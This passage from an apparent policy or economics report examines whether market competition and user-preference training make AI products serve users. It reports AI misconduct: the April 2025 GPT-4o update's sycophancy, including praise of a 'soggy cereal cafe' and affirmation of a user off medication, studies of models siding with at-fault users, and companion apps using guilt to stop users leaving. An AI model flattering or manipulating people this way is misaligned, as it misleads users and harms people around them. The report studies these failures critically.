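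The company can solve this problem by selling the check separately to regular users for up to $8, much as AI companies already sell cheaper and more expensive subscriptions. Priorities set by the weights in a reward signal are harder to sell separately because they shape a model that everybody uses. A rival can also solve the problem by building an assistant for regular users. Spence's result is about a monopoly, so it applies to AI only to the extent that users feel tied to one assistant, perhaps because it holds years of their notes and conversations. Even in a competitive market, an A/B test that counts returning users can overlook regular users' preferences, because someone who dislikes the new version but comes back anyway counts as a success.

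### Harm to people outside the deal

Premise 5, that what serves users does not harm others, fails when there are externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside the transaction. If the $2 of extra checks in the earlier example also prevented $50 of harm per user to third parties, such as the owners of websites on which the assistant acts, they would prevent $60 of harm in total. But website owners are not the company's customers, and selfish users won't pay to protect them. The company would still gain at most 10*d* from the checks and would add them only if *d* were above 0.2, however large the harm to others.

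Better information for users would not make the company take harm to third parties into account. If every user understood the checks perfectly, the company would add them because they spare users $10, and third parties would benefit only incidentally. If the checks spared users only $1, the company would leave them out even with perfectly informed users, and the $50 of harm to third parties would continue.

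But outsiders can sometimes reward restraint when the user wants to do business with them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a future in which people send AI agents to deal with one another. Each person picks either an agent that can only cooperate or one that is free to cheat, and the other side sees which. Some people are selfish. Others would cooperate with a partner who was likely to do the same, but they cannot recognize one another, and if there are too few of them, everybody cheats. An agent that can only cooperate solves their problem because anyone who sees it knows that its user can't cheat. In this model, a safeguard for others also benefits the person who adopts it, as premise 5 requires.

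In Ao and Wu's model the success does not last, because selfish people also see the restricted agent and cheat its users. The model assumes that types of people who earn more become more common, so the cooperators dwindle and demand for restricted agents eventually falls to zero. This is a strong assumption about how human character changes, and the paper has no data on whether it holds. Ao and Wu's more practical finding is that if people can refuse to deal with an unrestricted agent, everyone may end up using restricted ones, including selfish people, who would otherwise have nobody to trade with. This works only for harm to a trading partner, because a bystander has no deal to refuse.

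### Products people use because others do

Some products keep their users even though many of those users would prefer that the product did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether this is true of TikTok and Instagram among American college students. Their main samples included 291 TikTok users and 230 Instagram users, along with students who did not use the apps.

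The researchers first asked student users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. To encourage honest answers, they told students that a randomly drawn offer would go only to those who had been willing to accept that amount or less. They then asked how much students would want if all other participating students at their university also got an offer to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether students would pay, or want to be paid, to have all participants deactivate together, themselves included. The students knew that the researchers would carry out a campus-wide deactivation if they could recruit two thirds of the university.

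Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these average sums for four weeks:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted when others also had offers to quit | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| What all participants, including non-users, would pay for everyone to quit | $43 | $9 |

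The average user is $55 better off using TikTok than being the only one who has left it (first row), but $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had it (third row). A student who quit alone would therefore be about $79 worse off than if nobody had TikTok. The app is worth $55 to its users mainly because its popularity has made life without it unpleasant, so the first row alone overstates how much they benefit from it.

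Among people who used Instagram or TikTok but wished the apps did not exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users gave as their main reason. To check whether students were just hostile to technology companies or tired of their phones, the researchers ran the same experiment on navigation apps and found that only 5% of people wanted a world without them.

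The pattern is more reliable than the exact amounts. All the participants were students, and only about half of the users approached agreed to take part. The result is also weaker for Instagram, where 46% of users put a negative value on the app's existence, compared with 60% for TikTok. But when the researchers simply asked users whether they would prefer a world without the app, 57% of Instagram users said yes, compared with 33% of TikTok users. Still, these students knew the apps well and nobody had deceived them, so hidden quality cannot explain why they kept using something they would pay to remove.

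A company can profit from people's fear of being left out by making things worse for those who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues note that TikTok hides comments from people without accounts and X hides full threads. Such features raise demand without making the product better for its users. The researchers also don't think that more competing platforms would obviously help, because each would still gain from that fear.

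A chatbot is a less obvious trap than a social network, because it answers questions just as well if none of your friends use it. But students compete for grades, so other students' use can matter to them. Bursztyn and colleagues asked parents what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their teenager, in scenarios where between 20% and 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. Parents offered $1.83 more for every additional ten percentage points, and over 60% more in the highest scenario than in the lowest. In follow-up experiments, higher use by others did not make parents think better of the technology, which suggests that they were responding to pressure.

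Some of the parents also read that students with access to AI had later done nearly 20% worse in a test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on their children's skills, yet they offered just as much for the subscription. However, 57% of them preferred a world in which no student could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. Information did not fix the problem in this case, because a parent who acted on it when others did not would expect her child to fall behind. Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI* reports that 20% of the parents who supported a ban but allowed their own child to use AI mentioned that fear. But more than 70% of parents also thought AI would help their children in the short run, so many were buying something they expected to be useful.

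Peer pressure can also keep a better design from catching on. *Protective-Design Pre-Emption in Child-Facing Generative AI* (2026) lists peer pressure, late arrival, habit, restricted access and fewer features as reasons children may not take up AI tools built to protect them. Estonia launched a national school programme in autumn 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, and students did not get its learning app until the following January. By then a teenager could have been using an ordinary chatbot for years, as could all her friends.

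Social pressure sometimes suppresses demand instead. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, studied AI romantic companions, which carry a stigma. They found that the estimated value of a free companion turned positive only after they corrected for suppressed demand. So market behaviour may overstate how much people want social media and understate how much they want companions. Neither figure shows whether a companion is good for a lonely person, which is a question about needs.

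### Whether competition leaves room for a conscience

This section has so far assumed that the company cares only about money. Its owners may also care about other people, and in the example they would need to care only a little to prevent the harm. An owner willing to give up more than four cents to spare strangers a dollar of harm would spend the $2 to prevent $50 of harm, even if no user noticed.

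Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explains how competition can weaken that willingness. He treats ethical conduct as a good that owners buy less of when they are poorer. In his child labour example, a manufacturer who hires children has lower costs and cuts his prices. A competitor who refuses to hire children must match those prices, so he earns less and can less easily afford to refuse. Eventually he hires them too or goes out of business. Shleifer makes similar arguments about executive pay, flattering company accounts, universities' commercial ventures and bribes that reduce a firm's taxes. He thinks that in each case people blame greed for conduct that competition helped to spread.

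Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, reply that fiercer competition need not change conduct at all. It does make scruples cost more customers, but it also lowers the profit on each customer. A firm that makes $10 per customer and loses one customer in a hundred through its scruples gives up ten cents per customer. If competition becomes so fierce that it would lose ten in a hundred, but profit has fallen to $1 per customer, it still gives up ten cents. Dewatripont and Tirole prove that under certain conditions the two effects cancel exactly, and the firm chooses its level of ethical conduct, *a*, so that

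*αW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*).

The left side is the good done by slightly better conduct, multiplied by the weight *α* that the firm's owners give it. The right side contains the extra cost of that conduct and its cost to buyers, which is negative if buyers like it. The number of rivals does not appear on either side.

The proof assumes that firms can freely adjust their prices. Dewatripont and Tirole agree that competition makes conduct worse when firms can't do this and buyers prefer the less ethical product. A free chatbot may well be such a case, since its maker cannot lower the price to compensate users for an unwelcome safeguard. Dewatripont and Tirole also accept that very scrupulous firms may have to behave more like their competitors to avoid losses. Ponthière and Stevens (2025), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, put more weight on this last point and argue that competition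 drives such firms out of the market.

Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, found that the original result also requires buyers to see how each firm behaves. If buyers know only the industry's average conduct, a firm that improves shares the reward with its rivals, and with *n* firms the term *φ*′ shrinks to *φ*′/*n*. In the example of the $2 checks, suppose that users value the $10 of protection but can judge only how safe AI assistants are in general. A company that adds the checks then gains at most $2.50 per user if it is one of four equal companies, but at most $1.67 if it is one of six, so in the second case it leaves them out. More competitors therefore weaken the incentive to add the checks, contrary to what Sacks's case for many rivals would suggest. The effect reverses if buyers prefer bad conduct, because a firm then gets only part of the reward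 for behaving badly.

Shleifer is optimistic about the long run because competition makes societies richer, and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through the laws they support. He thinks their ideas of what is ethical improve as well. But he doubts that customers' disapproval will rescue a scrupulous firm in the meantime, since most people want cheap shoes and don't ask who made them. AI companies release new models every few months, so a remedy that depends on rising national wealth would come late for many of their users.

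Reputation can work faster. Shleifer notes that protests can discourage Nike from using child labour because its brand earns it more profit than an ordinary shoe manufacturer makes, and it can spend some of that on better conduct. A leading AI company with a trusted brand may be in a similar position. But the harm an AI tool does can be harder to detect than child labour, which anyone who gets inside a factory can see. It took an experiment with nearly a thousand students to find that an AI tool had left them worse at mathematics.

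## Training a chatbot on what users like

Premise 4, that what users choose shows what they need, should be most reliable where people choose a product for themselves and use it every day. ChatGPT in 2025 was close to this case, because the person who chatted with it usually also decided whether to come back or subscribe. Advertisers had no influence, because OpenAI had not yet tried to sell ads in ChatGPT by December, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

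### The update of April 2025

OpenAI came to care how often people used its products. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. They report that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track usage by the hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, later the head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because researchers did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

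Users' preferences had also become training data. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal report on a method that OpenAI staff called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers used their choices to train GPT-4o. Early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. But when OpenAI put one anonymously on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models and vote for one, it did far better than expected. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

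Caoui found that people tend to prefer models that also do better on standard tests. This may hold when companies build models to be capable and people vote on them afterwards, but a company that trains on the votes can win more of them without improving much else.

For the April update, engineers combined several changes, including better memory, fresher data and a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new signal was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But OpenAI later concluded that the changes, which had each looked good alone, had together weakened its main reward signal. That main signal had been limiting sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's good. The company had unintentionally lowered *w* in the earlier toy calculation.

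The engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and ran an A/B test on them. A version they called HH won. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. It then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a vibe check. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised the user extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

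OpenAI's own account is milder. It says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But the accounts agree that some testers had doubts and that the company went with the users in the A/B test, who were happy. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision. It also had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec already said models should avoid it and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

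OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, 25 April, and users began complaining right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists worse examples, including one in which ChatGPT congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

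The same statement described the restored version as "more balanced". That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI did not release a less flattering default model until August.

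Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases cannot show how many of the people would have become ill anyway, a question that OpenAI, among others, considers open. But the way OpenAI first learned of the problem counts against premise 4. In March, before HH existed, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Any measure of what users like would have counted these people as delighted customers, yet Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said their emails first alerted the company to the new behaviour.

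### GPT-5 and the pressure to win users back

GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

OpenAI also analysed a sample of conversations after the release and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. An A/B test based on averages would probably miss a change that harmed only the first group, since a trial with 100,000 users would include only about 70 of them.

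Many users disliked GPT-5. They found it colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. One user told Altman in an online question session that he should take people's strong bonds with GPT-4o "as a measure of success". Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over growth, using a label that OpenAI had applied in the spring to its work against sycophancy. He told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Safety work continued, and OpenAI said the same month that changes to GPT-5 had led to 65% fewer responses that fell short of its mental health guidelines.

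Google released Gemini 3 in November, and about two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that he told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Signals of this kind had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but they had also raised its daily usage. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. Altman believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from using the signals. Executives also overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the next model, GPT-5.2. The phrase "code red" may exaggerate the alarm, though. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen,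 said that management uses it whenever it wants everyone to concentrate on one thing.

The months from August to December come close to separating the effect of users' needs from that of competitive pressure. Users' needs cannot have changed much in that time, but OpenAI's lead over Google shrank, and management went from wanting a chatbot that validated people less to wanting one that would win them back. This is decent evidence that pressure affects what a company asks of its engineers. It is weaker evidence that pressure affects the models, because none of these reports shows that GPT-5.2 flattered people more than GPT-5 did, and OpenAI says it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. Pressure alone also can't easily explain why OpenAI made GPT-5 less agreeable while rivals were gaining on it, a change that many users resented.

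ChatGPT's growth recovered for a while, returning to more than 10% a month according to an internal message from February cited by Business Today (2026). By then users could choose a tone such as "friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot was. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI considered some people's preference for GPT-4o's conversational style when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It was also preparing to shut down GPT-4o, and a small group of devoted users begged Altman to keep it.

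Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reported in April that ChatGPT had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was struggling to keep subscribers. The company had also missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among business customers. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* had announced record numbers of daily and weekly users, which is compatible with these misses because a company can grow and still fall short of its plans. Part of the competition was over coding, and training a chatbot to flatter users does little to improve the code it writes.

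### Flattery as advice

The GPT-4o case involved one company over a few unusual months. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the problem is more general. The researchers collected 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions such as deception, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They included only posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be at fault. Eleven models from American, Chinese and European developers sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. Overall, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

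One of the models was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, well before the thumbs-up signal, so sycophancy did not begin with HH. It was also not limited to OpenAI. The researchers finished these tests in August 2025, so current models may behave differently.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot disagreed with them, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the responses about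 9% higher and their own likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher.

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those the chatbot had disagreed with, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had flattered.

The comparison is starker than most real choices between chatbots. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' preprint of the same title (2025), one chatbot in the live conversations was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. People unsurprisingly prefer approval to condemnation. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some of the people who grew more confident may have been right. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because a crowd had already ruled against the person. The effect on how right people felt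 was also larger in those disputes, at one and a half to two points. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison. When they tried neutral replies, people often read them as approval.

Participants frequently called the flattering chatbot objective, fair or honest. They had come for an outside opinion and thought they had received one, which makes sycophancy a hidden quality. Sycophancy can also harm people outside the conversation, such as a woman whose brother decides after talking to a chatbot that he owes her no apology, so premise 5 fails along with premise 4.

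### Saying goodbye

Companion apps sell friendship or romance with a chatbot, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. For each app, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used tactics to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt or the promise of something interesting. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz.

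The sixth app, Flourish, never tried to keep users from leaving in 200 goodbyes. It is a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. A single app cannot prove that the business model made the difference, but it shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressure to stay. The audit also cannot establish whether the other companies wrote the behaviour into their products or their models learned it in training, but in either case it is a value built into the system.

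De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for fifteen minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies at random. In another, 1,137 people saw the same kind of goodbye from a fictional company and rated, from 0 to 100, how inclined they would be to stop using its app.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Average time stayed afterwards | Inclination to quit the app |
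|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 43 |
| The companion grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer, but never because they were enjoying themselves. Curiosity explained why people stayed when the chatbot promised to say one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite. A company that counted minutes or messages would record all of these people as engaged users.

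If people act on their stated intentions, competition would discourage some of these tactics but not the most effective one. People who saw the needy and coercive replies wanted to quit. The reply that kept people longest, by suggesting the chatbot had more to say, did not increase that wish at all, even though participants recognised it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. The effects in the experiment were small, at less than a minute and a half of extra time, and only about 12 to 23% of conversations in the researchers' other data contained a goodbye.

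It is harder to establish whether spending more time with a chatbot harms people. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes two studies, an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. In the trial, people who used the chatbot longer each day tended to do worse on measures such as loneliness and emotional dependence. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to it more, so the researchers do not claim that heavy use was the cause. The researchers did assign participants to text, a neutral voice, or a more engaging voice, and those given the engaging voice fared no worse than the others. The automated analysis found that emotional conversations were rare in ordinary use.

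The study therefore gives little support to the idea that engagement is harmful in itself, but it casts doubt on the idea that engagement shows benefit. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", but in the study the people who used it most were, on average, doing worst.

### Who decides what is good for the user

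Someone who enjoys a flattering chatbot may reply that the chatbot's flattery is none of OpenAI's business. OpenAI's staff had a similar argument in 2020, when Replika was using the company's technology for its companions and many users were falling in love with them. Some thought this was dangerous for vulnerable people, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. In October 2025, it announced that adult users of ChatGPT would soon be able to have erotic conversations.

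The objection to paternalism is strong, because what people need depends on their own reflection, and a company cannot reflect for 800 million strangers. The designers of Amsterdam's Digital City made the mistake of trusting their own idea of what everybody needed. Earlier research by De Freitas and others found that AI companions can relieve loneliness, so a lonely person who says that GPT-4o helps may well be right.

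It has much less force as a defence of HH. No user had asked for flattery. OpenAI inferred the preference from clicks, and a person who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan has not agreed to be misled about the plan. When people found out what the chatbot was doing, many of them objected, and those objections were probably the closest thing to users' considered judgement that a company could get in one weekend. Removing flattery from the default setting overrode only a statistical pattern, since anyone who still wanted praise could ask for it in ChatGPT's custom instructions.

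The users who pleaded for GPT-4o are a harder case, because they knew the model well and still wanted it. They may have wanted its warmth more than its agreement, and a company can supply the warmth without the agreement. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from content and found that a warm, informal style did not change how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise. A chatbot could therefore be affectionate and still tell someone to ring his sister. The tone settings in the later GPT-5 models offer something like this. Not everyone will accept the substitute. One user quoted by Fortune wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o made the user feel it.

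Restoring GPT-4o to subscribers respected these people's choice and also kept their subscriptions. Outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more to OpenAI. Paternalism is about protecting people from themselves, so respecting a user's choices does not settle what the chatbot owes to the sister.

### When wants and pressure agree

In April 2025, competition pushed OpenAI toward what its users wanted. Users in the A/B test liked HH and came back more often, and more daily users would help OpenAI compete with Google. Users also needed candid answers, but only a few uneasy testers represented that need.

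A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen, and why the result can then reverse within days. Suppose that flattery makes users who don't recognise it 4 percentage points more likely to return, and makes those who do recognise it 12 points less likely. If *d* is the share who recognise it, the average change in the return rate, in percentage points, is

4(1 − *d*) − 12*d* = 4 − 16*d*.

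Flattery raises usage as long as *d*, the share of users who recognise it, is below 0.25. In an A/B test, users see only their own conversations and have no particular reason to doubt the chatbot's praise. If one in ten recognises the flattery, the return rate rises by 2.4 points and the flattering version wins the test. After release, people post screenshots, and users see that the chatbot also praises other people's ideas, such as a soggy cereal cafe. If four in ten now recognise the flattery, the same version lowers the return rate by 2.4 points.

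A subtler version might add only 2 points among people who don't notice it, but only one user in fifty would notice. It would raise the overall return rate by about 1.7 points, and the gain would last because users would see nothing absurd enough to post. GG may have survived for a similar reason.

The rollback is still good evidence for the argument from builders' needs. Within a weekend, public complaints outweighed a favourable A/B test, and no regulator had to step in. This is the kind of self-correction we should expect if the best version of the argument is right. It fixed the part of the problem that people could see and ridicule, but it is not obvious that more competition would have fixed the subtler part. In the example, a competitor's candid model would have a lower return rate than the subtle flatterer until users learned to tell them apart.

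GG's replacement by a less agreeable model needs another explanation. OpenAI had been publicly embarrassed, reports of harm were accumulating, and families would soon sue, all of which may have contributed. Conscience probably played a part as well. In June, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told colleagues about his team's work to protect vulnerable users. Some came up to him at lunch to say how much it mattered and to describe what had happened to relatives or friends. These employees shared a need with their users, and they learned of it from people they knew rather than from usage figures.

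OpenAI has promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Both changes would help, although people can stay satisfied for a long time with advice that has made them harder for others to get along with. Georgetown Law noted that by July 2025 the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged an independent review of them.

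## Advertising and the user who does not pay

Advertising did not cause ChatGPT's flattery of users in 2025, since OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT only in February 2026. OpenAI now also has advertisers as customers, and they want something from the user. Premise 3, that competition rewards builders who meet users' needs, now has to hold even when advertisers pay for the product instead of the people who use it.

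A company that makes its money from advertising sells people's attention. Its revenue depends on how many people use the product, how long they stay, how many ads they see and how much advertisers will pay for each ad, which depends on whether the ads lead to sales. Engineers can raise revenue by making the product better so that more people use it, but also by keeping people on it longer, showing more ads, or making ads harder to tell from other content. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes how social media platforms' business models rely on capturing attention, so the platforms aim to keep people entertained and looking at ads.

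Users still have some power because they can leave. Suppose a change to the product raises advertising revenue per remaining user by a share *g* and drives away a share *q* of users. It multiplies total revenue by

(1 + *g*)(1 − *q*).

If *g* is 20% and one user in ten leaves, revenue rises by 8%, so the company makes the change. If one in five leaves, revenue falls by 4%. A company that charges a fixed subscription and shows no ads gets no increase in revenue per user, so it loses revenue whenever a user leaves. Advertising therefore gives a company a reason to put up with some unhappy users, and a stronger reason to make changes that users don't notice, since *q* is then close to zero.

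### Radio

Early American radio stations could not charge listeners, because anyone with a set could pick up the signal. Many belonged to set manufacturers, department stores and newspapers, which ran them for publicity or to give people a reason to buy a radio. Secretary of Commerce Herbert Hoover told a conference in February 1922 that it was inconceivable to let the new medium be "drowned in advertising chatter", and the conference recommended a ban on direct advertising. That August, AT&T's New York station, WEAF, sold ten minutes of airtime to a property company to promote apartments in Queens. Hoover still objected in 1924, warning that radio would not survive if a president's speech became the meat in a sandwich of two patent medicine advertisements.

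Radio performers who had once appeared for nothing wanted fees, composers wanted royalties, and sales of radio sets could not pay for good programmes indefinitely. In 1922, David Sarnoff of the Radio Corporation of America proposed that manufacturers give a small share of their sales to support broadcasting, but the money came from advertisers instead. Within ten years, advertising agencies were producing many of the most popular network shows. From 1930, advertisers also paid for a ratings service, whose interviewers telephoned homes and asked what people had listened to the day before. Families too poor to have a telephone were therefore not counted, however often they listened.

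Britain had the same technology and listeners with much the same needs, but they paid for the BBC through an annual licence, and it carried no advertising. The BBC broadcast more talks and serious music and, on Sundays, a great deal of religion, in line with what its director thought listeners needed. The difference suggests that the source of the money mattered. Advertising sometimes gave listeners what they wanted when the BBC did not. In the 1930s many British people spent their Sundays listening to dance music from Radio Luxembourg, a commercial station that sold airtime to British advertisers.

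### Search

Sergey Brin and Larry Page described the same danger in search before they had a business. In their 1998 paper on the Google prototype, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". For example, the prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they thought a search engine that took money from phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to them. They added that even experts find it difficult to evaluate search engines, so the bias would be hard to see, which makes it what this report calls a hidden quality.

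Google started selling text ads in 2000. It labelled them and kept them apart from the ordinary results, and it has always maintained that nobody can buy a place in the ordinary ranking. The US government's antitrust case over search, which Judge Amit Mehta decided against Google in August 2024, put many internal documents on the record. They do not show Google selling places in the ranking, so on this point the two founders were too pessimistic about their own company.

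The documents do show pressure from advertising elsewhere. In early 2019, when advertising revenue was below target, managers looked for ways to increase searches. Ben Gomes, who ran search, objected in an email that his side of the company was getting too close to the money. He pointed out that Google could easily get people to search more by doing things that were bad for them, such as turning off spelling correction. Without it, people who mistyped a word would have to search again and would see a second set of ads.

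Mehta also cited a 2020 study in which Google found that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. He treated this as evidence of monopoly power. About nine in ten American searches went through Google, which had paid Apple and others billions of dollars a year to be the default, so unhappy users had few alternatives. The case therefore can't separate the effect of advertising from the effect of weak competition. Mehta also found that Google had the best search engine and had kept investing in it. A company that could let quality fall without losing revenue may still choose not to, out of conscience or concern for its long-term interests.

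### Facebook and Twitter

In January 2018, Facebook announced a change that seemed to favor its users. Mark Zuckerberg said the company would rank posts by how likely they were to start "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and relatives. He cited research suggesting that such interactions were better for people than passively watching videos, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

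Facebook staff had also been worried by a fall in comments and other activity during 2017, according to internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen took with her and the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021. The documents also show that engineers turned the goal into a score, giving one point for a like, five for a simple reshare or a reaction such as the angry face, and thirty for a substantial comment. People comment at length on posts that infuriate them. Facebook's researchers reported that the new ranking was having unhealthy effects on political and news content, and that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe complained that the ranking had pushed them toward attacks, and one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative.

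Staff proposed remedies, including one to reduce the advantage of posts that spread through long chains of resharing. According to a 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to apply it broadly if it materially reduced the interaction score. Facebook adopted it for some political and health content. The company has disputed that the 2018 change caused political division, which began earlier and has many causes.

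The Washington Post reported that when Facebook cut the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero in September 2020, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before. So for about three years, the extra weight had harmed users without helping advertisers. Competitive pressure explains why Facebook wanted a score for activity, but it doesn't explain why the extra weight stayed in the formula after employees had questioned it.

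Outsiders could better measure the effect of ranking on Twitter, because its users could switch between a feed ranked by predicted engagement and one that listed the newest tweets first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the two feeds in an audit in February 2023. They recruited 806 users, whose browsers collected around ten tweets from each feed at the same moment. The participants then answered questions about each tweet, including whether its author was angry, how it made them feel about the other political side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Each participant judged both feeds, so differences between people can't explain the result.

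A click on an infuriating tweet made the ranking more likely to show similar ones. Among political tweets, 62% of those the ranking picked expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility to the other side appeared in 46% of the ranked political tweets and 38% of the chronological ones. The ranked tweets also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Users slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall, but they did not prefer the political tweets it had chosen.

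Milli and colleagues then reordered the tweets by what people said they wanted to see. Angry and hostile tweets became rarer, but the new feed also showed signs of giving people more of what they already agreed with. Stated preferences are more considered, but they are still wants, and a feed that follows them exactly may leave out things a reader would be better off knowing.

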